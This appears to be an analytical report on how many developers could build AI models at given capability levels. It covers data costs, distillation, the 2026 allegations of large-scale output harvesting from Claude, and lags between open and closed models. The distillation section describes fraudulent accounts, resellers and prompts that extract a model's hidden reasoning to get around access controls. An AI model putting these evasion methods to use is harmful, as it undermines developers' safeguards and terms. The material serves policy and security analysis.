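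Vendors' sales give a firmer idea of the whole market. Mercor, which hires experts to write and check training tasks, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of large models (茄子, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, 2026). That is much less than the $8.9 billion that Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the same six months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

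Data costs are a larger burden for smaller developers. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, as cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That averages over $80 million each, more than half of what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. The $500 million figure comes second-hand from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it covers all labelling work, not only environments.

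But followers can buy much of the same data as the leaders. EconoTimes reported that SemiAnalysis believes Surge AI sold environments to Moonshot and Zhipu, and that those environments played a major role in improving both companies' models. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Getting data is therefore mainly a question of money for anyone the vendors will serve, though a government could cut off the supply, as the United States has done with chips.

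None of this is essential for building a model at GPT-4's level. OpenAI built GPT-4 before today's market for environments began, and the text and examples needed to match it are much easier to find now.

### Able but unwilling

Most companies that could build a model buy access to one instead. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Companies are Anthropic's biggest customers, and many now complain about the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

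High prices could push some of them to train their own models, but post-training an open model is cheaper. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, urges companies to do this with "a fraction of the resources required at the frontier". Foody runs Mercor, which sells the data for post-training, but the economics are sound. A company that takes this advice doesn't become a builder, because it is modifying someone else's weights.

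Willingness also depends on whether an organization thinks a result is worth pursuing, which can matter as much as the published details. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind was already working on large language models and finished training a better one, Gopher, seven months later. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google had the computing power to match GPT-3 when it appeared but took about 18 months to surpass it, apparently because few people there saw larger language models as a priority.

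By 2026 everyone in the industry knows what language models can do, so lack of attention no longer keeps anyone from GPT-4's level. It may still keep some developers from narrower abilities. If a developer announces that its model has a dangerous new skill, that could prompt others to look for the same skill, even if the weights stay private.

Governments may be willing to build a model but short of staff, since they struggle to compete with AI companies for researchers. They can instead sponsor people who already have the skill. For BLOOM, an open model from 2022, French state agencies contributed computing worth about $3.4 million while the company Hugging Face led much of the work. A government that wanted a secret model could sponsor a contractor in the same way.

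### Whether skill is only a delay

Some analysts would leave skill out of the count because engineers change jobs and methods leak. Companies recruit aggressively. In February 2026, Mercor offered staff at a rival data company signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million, according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026). The founder of UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old that was reportedly seeking a valuation of $2.5 billion, had helped train Alibaba's Qwen models. Vendors that serve several laboratories also spread knowledge of what works, and Denain and Wu point out that merely learning something is possible helps a competitor focus its research.

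For a fixed capability level and a horizon of several years, this view is mostly right. GPT-4's methods have had more than three years to spread, and the training run is now small enough for a small team to handle. The view is less convincing for a near-term count, because an actor that needs another 18 months to assemble a team won't be able to build the model in time. Job moves can also transfer skill between companies without adding to the total, as when most of Inflection's staff left for Microsoft. And bonuses of this size favour rich employers, which are already on the list.

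### Applying the adjustment

The estimator can adjust for these factors with two fractions. The skill fraction is the share of actors with enough money and chips who could also assemble the team and data by the stated date. Multiplying the number of actors with enough money and chips by this fraction gives the number who could build the model. Multiplying that result by the willingness fraction, the share of capable actors who would go ahead without the release in question, gives the number who would build it.

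| Starting list | Number | Skill fraction | Could build | Willingness fraction | Would build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's level: companies able to pay | 3,000 | 0.2–0.5 | 600–1,500 | 0.02–0.1 | 30–150 |
| Grok 3's size: developers with enough chips | 7–12 | 0.9–1 | 6–12 | 0.7–1 | 4–12 |
| Grok 3's size: companies that might rent | 30 | 0.1–0.3 | 3–9 | 0–0.2 | 0–2 |

These fractions are judgements. The 3,000 stands in for "thousands", and the 30 for "a few dozen". The lower skill fraction for GPT-4's level comes from a 2022 forecast of about 100 more developers of GPT-3-level models within two years if skill were no obstacle, and 20 after accounting for skill. The upper fraction allows for better tools and smaller training runs since then. Multiplying the lowest figures in the first row gives 12 willing builders, but about 30 are already known, so the range starts at 30 instead. The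 willingness fraction in that row is a guess based on the known builders, so the range of 30 to 150 is not an independent check on their number.

The skill fraction is close to 1 for developers with enough chips for a run of Grok 3's size, because nearly all of them have experienced teams. Using a low fraction for this group would exclude inexperienced teams twice. A cost estimate that assumes a first-time team, with a K of 10, also accounts for inexperience already, so it should be paired with the upper end of the skill range.

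## Adjusting for distillation from stronger models

So far we have assumed that developers work from public text, purchased data and their own experiments. Many also use distillation, which means training a student model on the output of someone else's stronger teacher model. Distillation lowers the cost of reaching a capability level that another model has already reached, so it adds actors to the count, but only while they have access to a teacher.

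### How distillation works

A developer starts with a pre-trained student, collects prompts covering the skills it wants, sends them to the teacher and saves the responses. It then discards the wrong or careless answers and trains the student to predict the rest word by word, as the student did with ordinary text in pre-training. Developers call this stage supervised fine-tuning and usually follow it with reinforcement learning.

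In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

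*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways a teacher model can help train a student: writing new training data, showing the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer, cleaning errors out of a dataset, and grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading needs a strong teacher when correctness is hard to check. A simple program can check a sum, but few models can judge whether a student has converted a large codebase to another language without breaking it.

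Access to the teacher's weights changes what the student can learn from each word. A developer that has the weights can see the probability p_T(w) that the teacher gives to every possible next word w. It can then train the student, whose own probabilities are p_S(w), to minimize

L = −Σ p_T(w) log p_S(w)

where the sum runs over all possible next words. Researchers originally used "distillation" only for this method. A developer using a hosted model normally gets just the word w* that the teacher chose, and minimizes L = −log p_S(w*). Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes both versions. The full set of probabilities is richer, because it includes the words that the teacher nearly chose.

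### What a student can learn

DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's 2018 language model BERT, was an early success of distillation. It kept 97% of BERT's measured performance with 40% fewer weights, and training it took about 3% of the compute Google had used for BERT, according to Epoch AI. That 3% is in addition to BERT's own training compute, so distillation saves compute only for developers who already have a teacher model.

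In 2025, DeepSeek similarly used about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of widely varying sizes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Weights in use at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
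| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student solves most MATH problems but scores only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. Distillation transfers methods for solving familiar kinds of problems well, but knowledge and harder reasoning need a larger student. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Safeguards may not transfer at all, since someone distilling a model has no reason to copy its refusals.

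The base model matters so much because DeepSeek used few examples. Its 800,000 examples contained about 4 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), while an ordinary pre-training run uses trillions. Most of the Qwen models' knowledge came from Alibaba's earlier training. Under the rule that modifying somebody else's weights is not building, an outsider who repeated DeepSeek's exercise on a Qwen model would not count as a builder. A distiller counts only if it pre-trains its own student, so distillation can reduce the cost of a training run but not eliminate it.

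### How much it saves

Epoch AI estimates that distillation can give a model nearly the same broad abilities for several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is thin. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models appear to have several times fewer weights than the models that taught them. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on questions that need a lot of stored knowledge. Savings on a single benchmark can be far larger, which is a reason to distrust claims based on only one benchmark.

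Distillation also replaces expensive data. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000, while 10,000 reinforcement learning tasks from a specialist vendor would cost $2 million to $20 million. The two are not equivalent, but a first-time developer can make substantial progress with the distilled data. The developer also pays for tokens as it uses them, and the teacher's owner supplies the chips that generate them.

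At GPT-4's level, a threefold saving would cut the cost of the final run from $600,000–$850,000 to roughly $200,000–$280,000. An estimator should apply that saving to the middle of the earlier cost range, not the bottom, because the bottom already reflects models that probably learned from stronger ones.

### The 2026 allegations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought it from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

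| Developer | Exchanges | Share of total | What it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about four-fifths | coding, tool use |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | about a fifth | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | under 1% | reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to these companies "with high confidence" based on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers, which gets around the practice of hiding a model's reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

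None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic announced no lawsuits. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that online reaction was sceptical, partly because Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books.

According to Just Security, OpenAI also told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting its models' reasoning, but did not say who was behind it.

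In September, Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, about nine times the February total. The exchanges ran from May to July 2026 and peaked at nearly 3 million a day, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and trained on its replies.

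The US government had taken up the issue by then. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign distillers, and a White House memorandum the next day described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" based mainly in China. In July, US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to AsiaOne, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

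In a joint US cybersecurity advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) described distillation as the core of the development strategy, "not merely a supplement", at six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that American companies distil too and that China would retaliate against any sanctions, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

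Some of the official claims do not fit the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released both models months before any of those three existed. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3. They also accuse Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, a charge that President Trump's science adviser had made in July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a Moonshot employee's reply that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Two weeks is long enough to fine-tune a model on new data but far too short to pre-train one.

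### Why the share is in dispute

Most people in this debate accept that Chinese developers distil American models, but they disagree about how much of those developers' progress comes from it. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

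CNAS argues that well-run, highly competitive firms would be unlikely to put so much money and ingenuity into distillation if it did not work. It adds that the gains compound, because a student model that starts reinforcement learning with better habits solves more of the problems and so learns from harder ones. CNAS also takes the weakness of China's data industry as a sign that Chinese developers rely on American models for training data. That last argument is now somewhat weaker, since the largest Chinese laboratories reportedly also buy heavily from American data vendors.

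Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a start on reasoning, and that the large gains come later, in reinforcement learning. At that stage the student has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are of little use. The hard parts are building varied tasks and reliable graders, which a developer must do for itself. Millidge's best evidence is an experiment in the R1 paper, in which DeepSeek trained a version of the model from a pre-trained base using only reinforcement learning. That version learned to reason, though it was less efficient and behaved somewhat oddly. Both sides of this debate have a stake in it. Millidge works at Zyphra, which also distils, while Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter limits on their chips.

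Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, takes a middle view in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly MiniMax's. That could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, for which Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data. Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. But on the same assumption they would total 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, close to the 4 billion DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen students to reason. That is a lot of data for a small company that wants a single skill, though very little for one training a frontier model.

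Lambert has since argued that distillation is losing importance as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. Distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field where it has no good examples. Lambert also wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open models have had trouble updating their recipes to use the newest models.

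The cleanest way to measure the effect of distillation would be to train the same model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the Chinese developers' base models nor their data, and that the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier. Benchmark comparisons are ambiguous because Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding and science, which might be the easiest skills to distil or simply the ones Chinese developers care about most. Analysts can also look for a teacher model's characteristic words and phrases in a student's writing, but these show only whether a developer used the teacher, not how much it gained.

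At GPT-4's level, the experiment's two final runs would cost less than $2 million at the prices estimated earlier, and a university group could do both. The result might not apply to frontier models, but it would replace a guess with a measurement at the capability level where the count of actors is largest. However, the public web now contains so much AI-written text that it is hard to train a model entirely without other models' output. Millidge doubts that Microsoft managed this when it set out to train a reasoning model that way.

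### What happens if access closes

Distillation cannot by itself produce the first model to reach a given level, but a student can outperform its teacher on particular tasks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, cites the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample to the White House's position that distilled models do not match the original's full performance. Any such lead has to come from the distiller's own training, so it should count toward what that actor can do unaided.

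Developers can make their models harder to distil by verifying customers' identities, looking for suspicious patterns across accounts, sharing what they find with competitors, hiding the models' reasoning, or giving suspected distillers slightly altered answers. They can also keep their strongest models private. Toner (2026) warned the Senate Judiciary Committee that some defences could backfire by making American companies less competitive or by drawing resources away from other threats, such as hacking and insider theft. Lambert thinks that no leading laboratory will soon stop selling access to its models, and that fully blocking distillation is close to impossible while laboratories sell access.

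If access did close, the number of distillers would fall gradually and unevenly. Developers could still use data they had already collected. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most, because large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products.

An open release removes this dependence. Anyone with a copy can query the model without an account, see its reasoning and full output probabilities, and keep doing so even if the developer changes its mind. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, pre-trained its Inkling model independently but used data generated by Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Thinking Machines therefore counts as a builder under the definition used here, though it had help from an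 open teacher. If Kimi K2.5 was trained on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic's allegations suggest, some of Claude's ability reached another American company that could not lawfully have copied it directly. Running a large teacher still costs money. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert guessed that a model with 8 trillion weights would need about 100 H100s, at around $10,000 a day.

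### Reporting two numbers

Nobody knows how much of followers' capability comes from distillation, so an estimator should report how many actors could build the model without distillation and how many could build it with distillation, and state which teacher models the second number assumes.

The earlier estimate of 600 to 1,500 companies able to build a model at GPT-4's level can serve as the count without distillation. It was based on 3,000 companies able to pay, at a cost consistent with trends in models published before 2024, most of which probably relied little on stronger teachers. A threefold fall in price should multiply the number of companies able to pay by three to five, adding 6,000 to 12,000. These would be smaller firms with fewer specialists, so the lower skill fraction of 0.2 is safer, which adds 1,200 to 2,400 builders. The count with distillation is then 1,800 to 3,900.

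| Could build | Without distillation | With any teacher | With open teachers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's ability | 600–1,500 | 1,800–3,900 | 1,800–3,900 |
| A run of Grok 3's size | 9–21 | 9–21 | 9–21 |
| A level only closed models have reached (illustration) | 7–13 | 13 | 7–13 |

Closing access to hosted models would not change the first row, because many open models are now better than GPT-4 and nobody can withdraw them. The number of companies that *would* build such a model probably stays at 30 to 150 with or without distillation, because they can already download better models for free. In the second row the amount of compute is fixed, so distilling from a stronger model cannot reduce it.

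The last row is a hypothetical case in which the seven American developers with enough chips could reach the new level unaided within a year, and the six Chinese companies in the September advisory could do so with access to closed teachers. An analyst who accepts the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of those companies' work would put the count without distillation at seven. One who accepts Millidge's argument would put it close to 13, because the six would reach the level anyway, a little later. The two analysts would give the same count for GPT-4's level but very different estimates of the effect of publishing a frontier model.

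## Measuring how quickly followers catch up

The estimates so far rest on money, chips and judgements of skill, and they can be tested against how quickly developers have caught up in the past. If dozens of developers can build a model of a given capability, several should do so soon after the first. In most measurements from 2025 and 2026, the first open model came two to ten months after the first model of the same capability. Few people have measured how many developers follow after that.

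### Looking back and looking forward

To measure a lag, an analyst picks a score, finds the first model and the first follower to reach it, and subtracts the dates. The leader is usually a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, and the follower is usually an open-weight model.

The measured lag depends on whether the analyst looks back from the follower's model or forward from the leader's. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so looking back from Kimi K2.6 gives a lag of five months. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on 7 August 2025. Moonshot's previous model fell just short of that in January, at 148.2, and Kimi K2.6 was the first open model to reach it, so looking forward from GPT-5 gives a lag of 8.4 months. Looking back from Kimi K2.6's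 own score misses this longer lag.

A regulator would like to know when an open model will match today's best closed model, but nobody can calculate that lag until the matching model exists. Published lags therefore cover only the gaps that followers have closed, and leave out any that are proving hard to close.

The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from the public release of the first closed model with at least the open model's score on a general index from Artificial Analysis to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model by then was Claude Fable 5.2,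 with 368.

### Estimates from three months to ten

Epoch AI estimated the average lag on its general index at three months in October 2025. Its next estimate, in May 2026, was four months.

A mid-2026 comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks separated public tests from private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret. For each benchmark, the researchers set threshold scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. They dropped a threshold if an untested model had probably reached it first, which left about 110 measurements. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones.

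In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. The short tasks range from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need ten years' experience. One of the network attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI had previously measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

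CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also assessed GLM-5.2 and judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Two more estimates cover narrower skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR on how long a task models can complete, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports results on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

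| Test | Measured | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| 17 benchmarks, public ones | mid-2026 | 4–6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, private ones | mid-2026 | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | June 2026 model | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | June 2026 model | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
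| AISI, long simulated attacks | July 2026 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Mozilla, length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general index | December 2026 | 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag is nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Leaked questions and tuning to the benchmarks, which also complicated Scher's estimates, raise public scores more than ability. Developers of open models seem to benefit more from this, which would make the public figure too short. The private figure probably overstates the lag. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped closed models reach thresholds early. Testers also tend to run open models through outside hosting companies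 to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host lowers the score. The true lag in general ability probably lies between the two figures.

Practical use points towards the longer estimate. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis study, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran their own tests and found that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5. They still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it.

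The lag also differs by skill, but not in a consistent direction. Epoch AI finds a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI finds a shorter one. The format of a test can also matter a lot. AISI found the same model four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long ones. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its estimated lags may be slightly too long.

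Every lag in the table is understated because closed developers hold models back before releasing them. The table counts from release dates because the dates when training ended usually aren't public. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos, the model family behind Fable, in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5 in June. Amazon's open model Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after that release, so the lag would be about nine and a half months if measured from mid-February.

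Release dates are the right basis for measuring how long the public had to wait for an open substitute. The end of training is a better basis for measuring how far ahead the leader's engineers were, so an estimator can add three to seven months to the published lag when a developer is known to have held a model back.

### How many followed o1

Each lag above measures the time until one developer caught up, so it doesn't show how many others followed. Followers often come in groups. In the last full week of April 2026, for example, three developers released open models of nearly equal ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Moonshot's and Xiaomi's models scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index and DeepSeek's scored 52, while the leading closed model, GPT-5.5, scored 60.

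An arrival curve shows more, because it records when each further developer reached a fixed level. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, is a good starting point. It was OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, so followers had to learn a new method as well as match a score. It scores 134.62 in Epoch AI's October 2025 data. The table lists the first model from each developer that can be shown to have reached that level.

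| Order | Developer and model | Date | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI, o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| 2 | DeepSeek, R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| 3 | xAI, Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 5.2 |
| 4 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 |
| 5 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 6.4 |
| 6 | Alibaba, Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | 7.5 |
| 7 | Moonshot, Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | 9.9 |
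| 8 | Zhipu, GLM-4.6 | by 30 September 2025 | at most 12.6 |
| 9 | Meta, Muse Spark | by 8 April 2026 | at most 18.8 |
| 10 | Xiaomi, MiMo V2.5 Pro | by late April 2026 | at most 19.4 |

The third developer reached the threshold about five months after o1-preview's release, and the fifth a little over six months after. The tenth took at most 19 months, and possibly less, because developers missing from the table may have reached the threshold earlier. Mistral, for example, fell 0.4 points short in May 2025.

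Two of the dates, DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, come from outside Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's comes from Raschka's figure of 130 days for R1, and Xiaomi's is based on its tie with Kimi K2.6, which is far above o1-preview. Zhipu's date is based on a later version of Epoch AI's index, in which GLM-4.6 scores about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. In both versions, o3-mini is well above o1-preview.

DeepSeek's place in the order is the least certain. On the SemiAnalysis tests, R1 fell 12 points short of the o1 level in January 2025, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated R1 in May, a lag of 8.5 months. Using that date would move DeepSeek from second to sixth, and the fifth arrival would be Alibaba in late April instead of DeepSeek's current successor in late March. Google could also move, since its Gemini 2.0 Flash missed the threshold by 0.05 points in early February, far less than the index's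 margin of error. These changes shift the third and fifth arrivals by a few weeks at most, so the overall curve is more reliable than any single entry.

For a level that only closed models have reached, the earlier illustration assumed that 7 to 13 developers could get there within a year. Seven are known to have reached o1-preview's level in that time, which matches the bottom of the range. But the illustration's list of developers would have been wrong, because it included Meta on the strength of its many chips, and Meta's Llama 4 fell about a point short in April 2025. DeepSeek had far fewer chips but was probably the first to follow. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits it with being "extremely quick to pivot to reasoning models", ahead of many American companies. Chip counts therefore give a fair estimate of how many developers can follow, but they are a poor way to predict which will be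 first.

A second, shorter curve shows how quickly developers reached GPT-5's level. Google passed it after 3.4 months, Anthropic after 6.0, Meta after 8.0, and Moonshot and Alibaba after 8.4. Counting OpenAI, six developers had reached it within eight and a half months, compared with seven and a half months for six developers to reach o1-preview's level. Anthropic had missed GPT-5's score by a tenth of a point in November 2025, which is within the index's error. Followers as a group were about as fast in 2026 as they had been a year earlier.

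### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and conclude that catch-up times have halved from each era to the next. They use different benchmarks for each era because developers eventually push scores on any test close to the maximum. In the first era, which ran to 2024, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B finally overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

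That trend is based on three points, and the last one depends on which model is taken as the start of the agentic era. Cloutier and colleagues start from Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the beginning of that era. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and it took six months for an open model to pass it. If GPT-5.2 were the starting point, the catch-up time would have fallen by less than a third between the last two eras.

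Extrapolating such trends has already failed once. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a line through the lags on Artificial Analysis' index and found that the gap would vanish around 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. His lags at release show no steady decline either. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but this forecast, like Doubleword's, assumes that past trends will continue.

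*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, makes a more theoretical argument for convergence. It compares a leader whose training budget grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 every year. Better chips and algorithms help both equally, and each extra unit of compute reduces a model's error by less than the one before.

The core of the argument fits in a line. Let g be the yearly growth in the leader's budget and s the yearly growth in what a dollar buys, counting both chips and algorithms. If the two developers start level, after t years the leader has (s × g)^t times its original effective compute and the follower has s^t times. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −γ. The difference in error between the two models is then proportional to:

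s^(−γt) × (1 − g^(−γt))

The second factor grows from 0 towards 1 as the leader outspends the follower. The first shrinks towards 0 as both models approach the error that training cannot remove. The gap therefore grows, peaks and then shrinks. This is consistent with Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

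The same assumptions give a very different answer in months. The follower reaches the leader's level of year t in year T, when s^T = (s × g)^t, which gives:

T = t × (1 + ln g ÷ ln s)

If algorithms double effective compute every eight months and chips double it every two years, as Gundlach and colleagues suppose, s is about 4 and T is about 1.9t. The follower then needs nearly four years to reach what the leader had after two, and the lag grows by about 11 months for each year of the leader's progress. The follower's scores can still converge with the leader's while this lag grows. The lag determines how long a capability stays exclusive, and the gap in scores affects how valuable that exclusivity is.

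Gundlach and colleagues list conditions under which even the scores might not converge. A new training method could force followers to start catching up again, and models that learn from synthetic data could acquire skills that imitating human text does not teach. In contests, a small advantage can decide the outcome, and a rival with exponentially growing compute may keep extending its lead. Computer security is such a contest, so converging averages offer defenders only limited reassurance.

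Leaders may stay ahead because they have more money to spend on computing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter doubles every nine months. Most of that capacity goes to the United States, where the leading closed developers are. In April 2026 Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* that he expected the best open models to fall behind in overall ability. He estimated that the leading closed models have three to five trillion weights and the largest open ones about one trillion, and noted that each increase in size brings technical problems that developers must solve before the model improves.

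The measurements only partly support Lambert. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and then grew on both public and private tests. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index that was above the trend. But since Lambert wrote, Moonshot has twice released open models within about three months of the closed frontier. The followers in these data are also companies whose own budgets are growing, while the ever-longer lag in the MIT model applies only to a developer whose spending stays flat.

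The lag to the first open model has fluctuated since 2024 with no clear trend. A forecast for the next year or two should assume a lag of three to six months on public tests and up to ten months on private ones.

### Claude Mythos Preview

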